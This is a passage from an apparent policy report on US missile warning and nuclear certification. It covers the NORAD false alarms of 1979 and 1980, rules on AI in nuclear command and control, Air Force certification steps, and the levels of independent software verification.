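The perfect detection record is also limited evidence of performance. Neither public summary gives the number of false reports, though the classified versions may well do so, and a system that reported every warm object on Earth would detect every missile too. The real events during the tests would have been things like test firings and space launches, so the testers depended on simulation for anything resembling a large attack.

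Before a major change to its SBIRS ground software, the Air Force ran the new software for a trial period in 2016 while the old ground system continued to operate. This cautious method would also suit a learned component. According to DOT&E, testers observed the new software's performance on actual events, simulated sensor data and playbacks of earlier events. They also found cybersecurity problems serious enough for DOT&E to send classified memoranda to senior commanders in May and to the Secretary of the Air Force in June. DOT&E's public recommendations included assigning dedicated staff and tools to defend the system. In an evaluation completed in 2019, testers again combined real events with accredited simulations, and they interviewed operators about training and human factors. DOT&E reported that the Air Force's test center had classified its findings.

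### Performance, safety and what is secret

A performance requirement states how well a system must do its job, such as detecting a given share of launches within a given number of seconds. A safety requirement limits a harmful outcome and usually calls for evidence about how the system fails. For missile warning, it might cap the chance that a broken computer would falsely show the President a large attack. The surety criteria contain many safety requirements, but the public rules on warning contain very few. Requiring accurate reports does have some effect on safety.

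The U.S. Air Force's Instruction 13-550, *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), is mainly about management, though one might expect to find the rules for missile warning systems there. It creates a council under the four-star commander of Air Force Global Strike Command, with a board and a working group below it, to oversee the service's share of NC3. A Defense Department council that Congress established oversees NC3 as a whole. The new edition of the instruction also requires the Air Force to protect its NC3 systems against cyberattack and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, a change that the Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Seeks “Resilient” Nuclear Command and Control* (2019) highlighted.

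The instruction includes a certification called mission worthiness. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center grants it after a technical assessment that a system "will perform in a known and understood manner". That would be a demanding standard for a neural network. But the certification covers the NC3 Weapon System, which is the U.S. Air Force's name for a set of radios, terminals, and messaging and conferencing equipment. The Air Force gives early warning radar as an example of something outside this system. The Air Force Chief of Safety sets nuclear surety standards and assesses nuclear weapon systems, but the instruction does not separately task that office with certifying warning software.

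The more relevant criteria are probably in an instruction by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 6811.01C, "Nuclear Command and Control System Technical Performance Criteria" (February 2014), whose contents are classified Secret. The Air Force took its definitions of the five functions of nuclear command and control from it. One of these functions, situation monitoring, includes collecting and assessing information on an adversary's forces, so the criteria very likely include something on missile warning. Performance criteria could easily include a limit on false alarms. In place of the Defense Department's own instruction on the subject, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015), the public website offered only a notice that the document is controlled. Strategic Command also redacted the ten measures it uses to judge regional warning.

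An older instruction comes closer to a public safety requirement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2007) required that improvements to nuclear command, control and communications deliver timely warning and ensure that "no action other than presidential-intended action will be taken". This would rule out a launch that nobody ordered but, like the surety standards, would not rule out one that a President ordered because of a false warning. The Joint Chiefs also wanted improvements to rely on "proven technology", so a program office proposing a neural network would have had to explain why it counted as proven. They may have replaced this text since.

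### Why warning relies on two kinds of sensor

The main protection against a false alarm is the pairing of infrared satellites with ground-based radars, which is older than any of these documents. The military calls this dual phenomenology because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical phenomena. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor in satellite data, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Falling space debris can look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning motor for the satellite to detect.

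The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If the satellites give a false indication in a certain hour with probability *s*, and the radars with probability *r*, the chance that both do so by coincidence is *s* × *r*. But both sets of readings also pass through computers and communications links, and a fault there could make the sensors appear to agree. If such a shared fault has probability *c*, the total chance of false agreement is approximately *s* × *r* + *c*. In an invented example where *s* and *r are each one in a thousand and *c* is one in 100,000, the chance of coincident sensor errors is one in a million, and a shared fault is ten times as likely. The software that combines the readings therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the sensors.

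Radar, the second sensor, also takes time to detect an attack. Hart and Goldwater wrote in a 1980 Senate report that satellites should detect a launch almost at once, radars on the American coasts should pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and the northern radars should see intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. Missiles from submarines may arrive well before the half hour that an intercontinental missile needs. Commanders may therefore have only infrared evidence during the first minutes of an attack, and a classifier working on satellite data would have its greatest influence then, before they could check its output against radar.

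Coverage is not complete either. According to Hayes, Strategic Command rates each type of sensor green when it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat may come. In the regional network, a green rating requires two satellites to view the whole area from different angles. The second view helps to locate and identify a missile, but it cannot replace radar because both satellites measure heat.

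### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Doubtful detections were routine for NORAD's crews. In the Senate report just mentioned, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine "missile display conferences" between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 that crews called to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about seven conferences a day in total. Only four events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the President.

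Two of those four began with real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for an attacking missile, and in March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch appeared to be on a course that could reach the United States. NORAD's computers caused the other two.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software on the operational system when data from a simulated attack entered the computers processing live warnings, and the screens showed a mass raid. The scenario must have looked fairly convincing, since it was written to resemble an attack. Officers rejected the warning after checking with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles.

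The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so that they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. Then the screens showed intercontinental missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's command center received its own indication of missiles from submarines.

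Hart and Goldwater gave three reasons why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all the main command posts as well as through NORAD. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

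NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and succeeded on 6 June. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again. Investigators traced the fault to an integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so other commands saw missiles. NORAD's own screens showed none because it had no display of the messages it was sending.

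Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been near nuclear war and argued that the whole system had worked, because people had caught the machine's mistake. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), said the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators have the better evidence on whether nuclear war was near, since senior leaders would have had to make many further decisions between starting an engine and using a weapon. But the June error was also easy for the officers to recognize. If a shared program had wrongly classified the sensor data and then sent the same plausible picture to every command post, two of the three clues would have been missing.

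The senators raised the related question of whether crews busy tracing false data could have recognized a real attack that followed it. The drills and checklists of the time could not establish whether they could.

### What the auditors found and what changed in testing

In 1981 GAO attributed the false alarms to mistakes in operating procedures and to insufficient software checks on outgoing warning messages. It also described an organization that would have struggled to prevent them. By then the upgrade of NORAD's computers had grown to 84 machines and more than 10 million software instructions, and it was five years late. In 1975 eight contractors were working on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had insisted on standard military computers that were too slow for the work, and NORAD had put off 49 warning requirements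 for lack of capacity. GAO had published three critical reports since 1978, but they focused on management and capacity and did not prevent the errors in testing and messaging.

NORAD had kept no records of false information from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, so no one knew how often such errors occurred. Its spokesmen told the senators that the errors might happen two or three times a year.

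The most important change was to move testing off the live system. The Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility in Colorado Springs that duplicated the functions of NORAD's computers and had no physical or electrical connection to them. Engineers could develop software there and test it under heavy load without risk that a simulated raid would reach a real display. The facility began limited work in September 1980. NORAD also changed the line-checking messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, added error-detecting codes, and installed a display and alarms so that its crews would know what they were sending. GAO reported that the commander of NORAD now released all outgoing warnings. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare the direct sensor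 data with NORAD's.

Each of these measures addresses a fault that had already occurred. GAO accepted that the sensors could produce false alarms again, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Four years later GAO (1985) told Congress that the causes had been "a 46 cent hardware chip and lax test procedures", and that the general state of the system was similar to what it had found in 1981. NORAD still had incompatible computers and was waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

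Four major Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning, and Senators Hart and Goldwater recommended that a single commander manage its resources. They also wanted the people who decide whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, though nobody they asked disagreed. A software package that both assessed the attack and drew up response options would weaken that separation, even if people approved each step.

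### Law and policy on AI

No public US rule specifically covers the reliability of machine-learning components in missile warning. The closest rules deal with human control, autonomous weapons and the testing of AI in general.

The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Missile warning informs that decision, so the promise can be read as requiring people in the warning process too. It does not specify what they must do or how much they must be able to check, so an officer who approves a model's classification without seeing the sensor data might satisfy it.

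The review is a policy document that a later administration can change. Congress put part of the idea into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which declares that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's nuclear decision requires positive human action. For missile warning, the declaration is narrower than the review because it protects the execution of a decision and does not mention the information behind it. It also does not have the force of a prohibition. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a prohibition in a 2023 bill, which would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass, and it would not have affected a warning classifier.

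Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is more specific about engineering. The January 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A warning satellite and its ground software carry no weapon and select no target to attack, so its requirements would not normally apply to them.

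The guidance on testing is more likely to apply. In December 2024 the department published Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E oversaw the testing of SBIRS, so a successor with a learned component could come under the manual. The manual covers how to plan and conduct tests, but it does not set the error rate that a missile warning model must achieve. That figure would have to come from the program's requirements or from the certifier.

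### What commanders have said they want

Senior officers have been enthusiastic about AI in nuclear command, though mostly for jobs other than recognizing missiles. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects their remarks from a symposium that year and two speeches in late 2024.

Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, mainly because of the volume of data and the need for speed. In his most concrete example, AI would choose the fastest and most secure route to carry an order from the President to the forces, among many routes, some of which an enemy might have compromised. That use would be closer to the weapons than missile warning is. It would probably fall under the Air Force's mission worthiness certification, and possibly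 under the surety criteria if the software could interpret or alter a signal that operates a weapon.

Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and identify trends in cybersecurity. She acknowledged that putting AI into NC3 carried risks and proposed to reduce them through "robust testing, validation" and oversight. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that the command was developing decision support tools that used AI under human leadership. A month later he said he wanted to give a President options in minutes rather than the hours it might now take. He said AI could also save time on intelligence products and the status of his forces.

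Neuman said that AI is only as good as its data and that, if the data were corrupted, there would be no way to tell whether the output was right, so a human had to make sure of it. But he had also argued that AI was necessary because the communications operator could not determine the safest route unaided, which makes it unclear how a person would check the AI's choice. A person can check a machine only with independent evidence and enough time to use it, and simply placing someone at the end of an automated process would not provide either. The officers of June 1980 had a separate feed from the sensors and a few minutes to check it.

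Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, gave the firmest assurance, saying that the President would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. This commitment still allows extensive use of AI in missile warning. A model could filter the satellite data, rank the possible launches and recommend a level of confidence before the President makes that decision.

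Such a model would most likely be used in the software that turns satellite readings into warning reports. The Space Force is replacing much of that software through its Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) program. In September 2025 a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data processing from FORGE for operational use. Space Operations Command said it improved speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. FORGE will serve the SBIRS satellites and their successors, so a machine-learning component approved for it could affect most of the infrared evidence that crews receive. Hayes assumes that AI already supplements the warning network but gives no example.

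### Whether a warning model has a standard to meet

A machine learning model for missile warning would have to pass the same certification as any other warning software, because the certifier looks at the reports a system produces. A system that missed launches or regularly confused fires with missiles should fail its trial period, whether its decisions were based on a programmer's thresholds or a network's parameters. Strategic Command describes the rate of false reports as adjustable, so it may also have set a secret limit on that rate.

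None of the public rules sets an assurance standard specifically for the model, meaning a required level of evidence that it will behave acceptably in conditions nobody has tested. The program office, the testers and the certifier therefore decide how much evidence is enough. Reading the code reveals so little about a learned component that they have to rely more on trials. The trials are weakest for a large attack, which testers can only simulate. If the developers trained the model on similar simulations, it could score well by learning features that real missiles do not share. Keeping the developers away from the test data would help, but it would not correct an error common to the training and test simulations.

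## The steps from a proposed change to a certified system

Software that the surety criteria do cover has a much better documented path to approval than missile warning software. Instruction 63-125 describes that path. The Department of the Air Force issued it in January 2020 and last amended it on 17 March 2026. The amendment mostly updates links and terms, but it also introduces a Nuclear Certification Analysis Tool, which program offices use to submit and track their applications. The instruction still cites Instruction 91-103 for the details of nuclear safety design certification, although Instruction 91-101 replaced that document in 2020.

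### Certifying the design and certifying the users

Nuclear certification has two elements. The program manager obtains design certification, which concerns the equipment and its procedures. The lead command, which represents a system's users in dealings with the program manager, obtains operational certification, which concerns the people who will use it. Design certification has up to four components:

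- Compatibility: the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center confirms that the aircraft, missile or equipment fits the weapon physically, electrically and environmentally.
- Nuclear safety design: the Air Force Safety Center confirms that the design meets the safety criteria.
- Weapon system safety rules: the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves them.
- Technical orders: the office that manages the system's manuals confirms that the written procedures are complete, accurate and safe.

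A small change may need only one or two of these components. The components that a project needs should be complete before the lead command finishes operational certification.

For operational certification, a unit's members train in the nuclear mission and nuclear surety, and they enter the program that screens them for reliability. The unit must then earn a "Ready" rating on an initial nuclear surety inspection. Once the first unit earns that rating, the Air Force considers the whole system nuclear-certified. Later units must pass their own inspections before taking on the mission, so a certified aircraft type may still have many squadrons that cannot use nuclear weapons.

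### From impact statement to plan

The Department of the Air Force divides the process into four phases: identification, execution, fielding and sustainment. Identification begins when a program manager decides that a new system or a modification could affect nuclear certification. The program office then writes a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the change and how the office expects it to affect each part of certification. The statement is due at least 45 days before the office asks contractors for proposals or reaches an equivalent milestone, when it can still add certification work to the contract.

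The statement goes to the Certification Management Team at the Nuclear Weapons Center, which circulates it to the "process owners", the organizations responsible for each component. If they find no impact, the team sends a letter saying so and the process ends. Otherwise the team writes a basic Certification Requirements Plan, listing what the program must do and what evidence it must supply. The program manager expands this into the full plan, with methods, responsibilities and dates. Every process owner involved signs it, and the team approves it. If the program changes, the office must revise the plan and collect signatures again.

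A program manager who wrongly decides that a change has no nuclear effect may never submit a statement. The lead command also looks for changes that affect certified systems, and the Safety Center reviews modifications. These checks offer some protection against the mistake, but each depends on hearing about the change.

| Paper | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Who signs or approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
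| Nuclear Certification Impact Statement | Program office | Process owners | Program manager |
| Certification Requirements Plan | Program manager, from the team's basic plan | Process owners, who also sign | Certification Management Team |
| Nuclear Surety Evaluation | Program manager | Safety Center, sometimes with an independent evaluator | Safety Center issues a certification letter if satisfied |
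| Operational Certification Letter | Lead command | Certification Management Team receives it | Lead command |
| Nuclear Certification Summary | Certification Management Team | Team checks that every action in the plan is complete | Commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center |
| Entry on the Master Nuclear Certification List | Certification Management Team | Units check their equipment against it | No separate signature |

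### Carrying out the plan

The execution phase begins when the team approves the plan. For an aircraft, compatibility work may include tests of the equipment the crew uses to monitor and control the bomb. The Nuclear Weapons Center decides whether to test with Sandia National Laboratories, which acts for the Department of Energy. When the work is complete, the center issues a statement defining the aircraft configuration it found compatible.

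For nuclear safety design, the program manager writes a Nuclear Surety Evaluation once the design is stable, typically before full-rate production. Under Instruction 91-101, the Department of the Air Force expects the evaluation to address all the hardware and software criteria and to recommend certification, with restrictions if the design falls short. The Safety Center can ask for a second, independent evaluation, usually by the Nuclear Weapons Center, to confirm that the first is complete and correct. Critical software also needs independent verification of its code.

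If there is no safety study, the program manager must submit the evaluation at least 60 days before the certification is needed, and the independent evaluator must report at least 20 days before it is needed. If both submit on the last allowed day, the evaluator has only 40 days to report and the Safety Center has only 20 to decide. An evaluation that supports a safety study is due 120 days before the study begins.

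Writers of technical orders must mark the steps that protect nuclear safety, and technicians must perform those steps exactly as written. The Safety Center wants designers to build safety into the equipment so that fewer of these steps are needed, because a person can skip a step in a checklist.

When the design work is complete, the Nuclear Weapons Center can issue a Design Certification Summary. The item then appears on the Master Nuclear Certification List with the status "Design", but it still cannot support nuclear operations. After the remaining actions, including any operational certification, the center's commander signs the Nuclear Certification Summary and the status becomes "Nuclear". The list is the only authority on whether an item is certified, but reading it requires credentials for a government network, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a particular version of an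 aircraft's software.

### How the Air Force makes safety rules

Some safety rules apply to every nuclear weapon. In its Manual 3150.02, the Department of Defense prohibits using nuclear weapons for troubleshooting unless a specific rule allows it, and normally requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with one. Other rules are specific to one system, and the Air Force publishes these in separate instructions for systems such as bombers, strike fighters and intercontinental missiles. The rules set limits on authorized operations but don't themselves authorize any. A military department may make the rules stricter but may not loosen them by itself.

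A Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group studies the system and drafts the rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023) gives permanent votes to two Air Force commands, two headquarters offices, the Department of Energy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Navy, the National Security Agency, Strategic Command and others can vote when a study concerns them. The chair, who comes from the Safety Center, votes only to break a tie.

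Members must not be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system they study. They must form their own judgments, but they also represent the interests of the organizations that sent them, including the commands that buy and operate the weapons. A member who disagrees with the majority can attach a signed minority opinion to the report. The Air Force can reject the group's conclusions but must explain why. These rules make objections harder to suppress, but the group is still not fully independent.

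The group can conduct six types of study over the life of a system:

| Study | When it occurs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Before full-scale engineering development | To identify safety concerns while the concept is easy to change |
| Preliminary | Shortly before the critical design review | To find deficiencies in the detailed design |
| Interim | Around the production readiness review, if the design or planned operations have changed significantly | To determine whether the system can still meet the surety standards |
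| Pre-operational | Early enough for rules to be in force 60 days before the system enters service | To determine whether it meets the standards, and to draft its first rules |
| Operational safety review | In the second year after the first rules are approved or the first weapons delivered, then at least every five years | To reconsider the design, procedures and rules after experience in use |
| Special | Whenever the need arises | To investigate accidents, unsafe conditions or changes, including software modifications |

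Only the last three can propose safety rules. During a pre-operational study, the group visits a unit and watches crews handle training weapons. It also watches them process launch orders, using substitute training materials, to see whether they respond to a valid message with the right actions. The group examines command and control only from the point when the order reaches the unit, so its studies, like the software criteria, do not cover the warning that led to the order. The U.S. Air Force's instruction on these studies does not apply to the Space Force or its warning satellites.

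Two kinds of technical analysis support the studies. An inadvertent launch analysis covers how component failures, human errors or both could cause an unintended launch or release. Analysts often use a fault tree, which starts with the unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In an unauthorized launch analysis, they consider deliberate acts and look for weaknesses in the system's design and operation. The Department of Defense restricts the unauthorized launch reports to people who need to know their contents.

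If the group finds that a system violates a surety standard, it can recommend immediately restricting the system's use until the problem is corrected. It classes a recommendation as urgent when the system meets the standards now but may soon stop meeting them. The Department of Defense also allows the group to draft rules under which operations continue "with an identified vulnerability", while keeping the system as safe as operational requirements permit. A system operating under approved safety rules therefore may not fully meet the standards.

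The Air Force sends new rules to the Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, who coordinates them with the Joint Staff, the Department of Energy and others before the Under Secretary decides. The Department of Defense allows 42 days from the end of the study to the Under Secretary's approval, and 60 days until the military department distributes the rules. In an emergency or when time is short, the Under Secretary can give interim approval for up to six months. During that period, units may store, maintain, transport and train with the weapons, but may not use them in exercises. They may conduct other operations with the weapons only in response to a valid release order.

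### When a system misses a requirement

Sometimes a program cannot meet a design criterion, or could do so only at great expense. Suppose an older aircraft computer lacks the memory for a required self-test, and the program office proposes that technicians run an equivalent test from ground equipment before loading a weapon. The office needs a deviation, and under Instruction 91-101 it must send the request through the lead command before the Safety Center reviews it. The substitute test also needs the usual probabilistic risk assessment.

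The lead command accepts the operational risk. The executive in charge of the acquisition program cannot, which keeps a person under schedule pressure from accepting a danger on behalf of the crews. The lead command must consult the combatant commander if the decision affects a nuclear system's fighting capability. The criteria are supposed to keep risk at or below "high", but the Department of the Air Force has a process for accepting higher risks, in which the Surety Group and the Under Secretary's office identify the right official to accept them and obtain that person's agreement.

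Instruction 63-125 allows the analysis to be qualitative or quantitative under the ordinary military standard for system safety, while Instruction 91-101 calls for probabilities on its extended nuclear scale. A program office would be wise to follow the stricter Instruction 91-101, because the Safety Center wrote it and will judge the result.

Major commands report approved deviations every year. The Chief of Safety catalogs them and gives the Air Force's top general a consolidated report. The Department of Defense also uses "deviation" to mean breaking a safety rule in an emergency, which it generally permits. Even then, nobody may use a weapon without a valid and authenticated order.

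### Fielding a change and keeping it certified

After certification, the program manager recommends releasing the item and the lead command authorizes the release, with restrictions if necessary. A new item reaches its users through a technical order, and a modified one usually through a time compliance technical order, which directs units to make a one-time change.

The Department of the Air Force also permits release before certification is complete when a command urgently needs a software fix for conventional missions or a unit needs new equipment to train for its inspection. The command or unit can use the item for those purposes, but not in nuclear operations.

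In the sustainment phase, units report defects in certified equipment through nuclear deficiency reports, which the Air Force calls Dull Sword reports. The Safety Center and the program office look for trends in these reports. The Safety Center can withdraw a design certification if analysis, testing or experience shows that an item isn't safe enough. A change that affects certification sends the item back to the identification phase.

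Units and depots also check what they have against the master list. In a June 2025 supplement for its maintenance depot at Warner Robins, Georgia, the Department of the Air Force identifies software by part number and computer program identification number, or by "software data loadout" for the F-35A fighter. If any character differs from the list, the software counts as uncertified until someone resolves the discrepancy. A missing number does not count as a discrepancy if the others are correct. Because the check covers only identity, it would catch the wrong version of a program but not a fault in the right one.

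### A software update from start to finish

A hypothetical update to the program that manages the weapons on a nuclear-capable fighter adds support for a new conventional missile and changes the code that sends a Safing Command to a nuclear bomb. In this example, the Air Force wants the update certified by 1 October 2028.

The program office submits an impact statement at least 45 days before it asks the contractor for a proposal. It should mention the Safing Command prominently, because a reader might otherwise take the update for a conventional one. The process owners would probably identify the following work:

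1. The Nuclear Weapons Center and Sandia consider whether to test the aircraft's connection with the bomb again.
2. The Safety Center specifies the software criteria that apply and the independent verification the code needs.
3. The Safety Center considers whether the change affects surety enough to need a special safety study, and perhaps new safety rules.
4. The technical order office checks whether loading crews or pilots need new steps.
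5. The lead command decides, in coordination with the Safety Center, whether a unit must pass an initial inspection.

The program manager puts this into a Certification Requirements Plan, which the process owners sign. If no safety study is needed, the Nuclear Surety Evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and any independent evaluation by 11 September. A special study in early June would move the Nuclear Surety Evaluation deadline up about six months, to early February. The contractor would then need a stable design by winter, so the program office should ask the Safety Center about a study at the start.

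Suppose the verifiers find that the aircraft can lose a Safing Command when the pilot selects the new missile at the same moment. The program office can correct the code and repeat the affected tests, or request a deviation. Correcting the code is the better choice here because the fault could leave a weapon in an unsafe state. If the repair takes until December, the lead command might release the update in October for conventional missions only. Aircraft assigned to nuclear missions would have to keep the old, certified version in the meantime, and maintenance crews would have to keep the two versions separate.

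Once the repaired version passes, the Safety Center sends its letter to the Nuclear Weapons Center, which also collects the other approvals. The Nuclear Weapons Center's commander signs the summary, the team adds the version to the master list, and the lead command authorizes its release for nuclear use. If the contractor later corrects an unrelated error in the same program, the new version has different identifying numbers. If the change could affect certification, the program office must submit another impact statement. Nuclear units cannot use the new version until it is on the master list.

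### How long certification takes

The F-35A is the best recent public example. In October 2021 the Air Force announced that F-35As had dropped mock B61-12 nuclear bombs in Nevada, completing the flight tests for design certification. Russ Goemaere, a spokesman for the F-35 program office, told the news site Breaking Defense in March 2024 that the aircraft had received nuclear certification on 12 October 2023. He said the certification took 16 government and industry organizations more than ten years and came ahead of schedule. The United States had promised its NATO allies to finish by January 2024.

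During the ten years, engineers were still developing both the bomb, which entered production only in late 2021, and the aircraft's ability to carry it, so the full period does not show how long the paperwork took. The two years between the last flight test and certification better indicate how long the later steps can take, although they too included more than the Safety Center's review.

Congress has allowed a similar interval for the B-21 bomber. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, it required the Air Force to certify its next bomber for nuclear weapons no later than two years after the aircraft first became operational. The bomber could therefore enter conventional service before that certification.

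The Department of Defense's timetable for safety rules appears optimistic compared with the Air Force's planning figures. The Air Force advises scheduling a pre-operational study at least 24 months before a new system enters service. It allows up to 225 days after the study for the Under Secretary's approval letter to arrive, more than five times the 42 days in the Department's timetable.

A program manager has grounds to complain that certification causes delay. Several organizations must sign the plan, and each can hold it up. A safety study takes months to arrange, and its chair assigns tasks nine months in advance. A late finding can force a contractor to rework finished code, because the program office has no authority to accept the risk and proceed.

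Judging by its published procedures, the Safety Center wants programs to start the certification process earlier. The first studies are done before the design is final so that the developer can make changes at reasonable cost, and the impact statement is due before there is a contract. Limited release lets a system begin conventional work while nuclear certification continues. On this view, safety problems are discovered at the end mainly because the program office started too late.

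That answer is convincing for a new bomber, whose developers have years to plan. It is less convincing for software that changes several times a year, because however early the program office begins, each new version that could affect certification needs at least an impact statement and a review. If the office has kept the nuclear critical code separate, most updates should receive a letter of no impact. Otherwise the office will have to release updates less often or fly its nuclear aircraft with older software.

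## Choosing and carrying out independent verification

The time it takes to certify a software update depends largely on the kind of verification it needs. Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 describes three kinds. The strictest is Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), which includes a search for sabotage. Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) checks that software meets its nuclear safety requirements. Nuclear Safety Regression Testing repeats selected tests after an update that should not affect nuclear functions. The Safety Center's Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch decides which kind each component needs, so a single update may involve all three.

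| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | Software can generate, alter or validate a Critical Signal | Software carries targeting or navigation data, or tests critical components | An update leaves the nuclear code unchanged but affects software that interacts with it |
| What it must show | The software meets its safety requirements and does nothing else that could violate safety | The software meets its safety requirements | The update has not disturbed Critical Signals, including Safing Commands |
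| Who does it | An independent organization | An independent organization | The developer, or an organization the program office designates |
| What it delivers | A verification plan and report, with added security procedures | A verification plan and report | Test results in the Nuclear Surety Evaluation |

### What triggers each level

NSCCA applies to all nuclear critical software and to software that, without human involvement, protects a weapon from intruders or abnormal environments. If people help protect the weapon, NSATE is enough. Security systems that the National Security Agency has certified need neither.

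The department normally expects NSATE for software that carries targeting data within an aircraft or missile, software that supplies navigation information, and custom software that relays Critical Signals. It also expects NSATE for much of the software in test equipment, because a tester that wrongly passes a damaged part could leave a weapon system unable to make its weapon safe. An update that changes only the numerical limits of a test doesn't trigger another NSATE, although a badly chosen limit could have the same result.

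Regression testing is only for updates to certified systems. For example, a custom-built converter that forwards an encrypted prearm signal it cannot read would probably need NSATE when new, but later updates normally need only regression testing. The Safety Center can also require regression testing when many small changes have accumulated over several releases, even if none seemed important alone.

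Moving a program to a different processor, or rebuilding it with a different compiler, can trigger NSCCA or NSATE again even if the source code is unchanged. The verifiers then concentrate on the effects of the new processor or compiler. If an update only requires rebuilding unchanged critical software with the same tools, regression testing can be enough, but the developer should show that the critical software is identical to the certified version.

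### Six modules of an imaginary bomber

| Module | Verification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon control program, which turns the crew's consent into a prearm signal | NSCCA | It generates a Critical Signal |
| Maintenance log in the same unpartitioned memory as the weapon control program | NSCCA | A fault in the log could change the weapon control program's data |
| Program that merges inertial and radar navigation into one position | Most likely NSCCA | It affects the navigation signal that allows the bomb's fuze to work |
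| Radar navigation program that feeds the merging program | No NSATE, if the program office documents the reason | An independent source uses a different physical method |
| Ground tester that checks weapon release equipment before installation | NSATE | It determines whether a critical component is fit to install |
| Fuel program on a separate processor, updated to support a new pump | Regression testing | It sends the aircraft's weight to the weapon control program |

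The maintenance log has no nuclear function and needs NSCCA only because programs that share memory can overwrite each other's data. If the log reserves space for 100 entries and a bug lets it write a 101st, that entry could overwrite the value that records whether the crew has consented to prearm the bomb. Engineers could avoid this by running the log on its own single-core processor, or under an operating system that strictly separates the memory of different programs. A multi-core processor doesn't solve the problem by itself, because its cores generally share memory.

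The program that merges the radar and inertial data needs more verification than the radar navigation program because a fault in it could defeat both sources at once. Software that combines satellite and radar warnings deserves close scrutiny for the same reason. There is some evidence that this kind of software is risky. *Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems* (Hecht, Hecht and colleagues, 1994), a study for the nuclear power industry, reported that software for managing redundancy and tolerating faults was a leading cause of serious failures in at least one environment.

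### Software that changes often

Many commercial developers use continuous delivery, in which each new version that passes automated tests goes to users within days or hours. The Department of the Air Force forbids this for software that needs NSCCA or NSATE, because it would bypass the independent verifiers. The department also does not certify components of nuclear critical software individually, since components that are safe alone may be unsafe together.

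Other software on the same aircraft can use continuous delivery if the designers isolate it from the critical software. The critical software must not accept data or commands from the frequently updated software. The critical software can send status information out, but only automatically and over a one-way link. The frequently updated software must also be unable to decrypt Critical Signals. The independent verifiers review this design and the release process, and the program office runs automated regression tests on every release. If the Safety Center and the verifiers are satisfied, the office can issue regular updates without a new design certification each time.

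These conditions are restrictive. The bomber's fuel program would not qualify, because it sends the aircraft's weight to the weapon control program. The designers would have to get the weight from another source or keep the fuel program on the slower schedule.

### From the certification plan to a test

For NSCCA and NSATE, the verification organization starts with the requirements that the Certification Requirements Plan assigns to the software. It derives nuclear safety objectives from them, which are high-level goals, and then derives more specific nuclear safety requirements from the objectives. Its procedures and tools come from those requirements. For the fighter update that changes how the aircraft sends a Safing Command, the steps might look like this:

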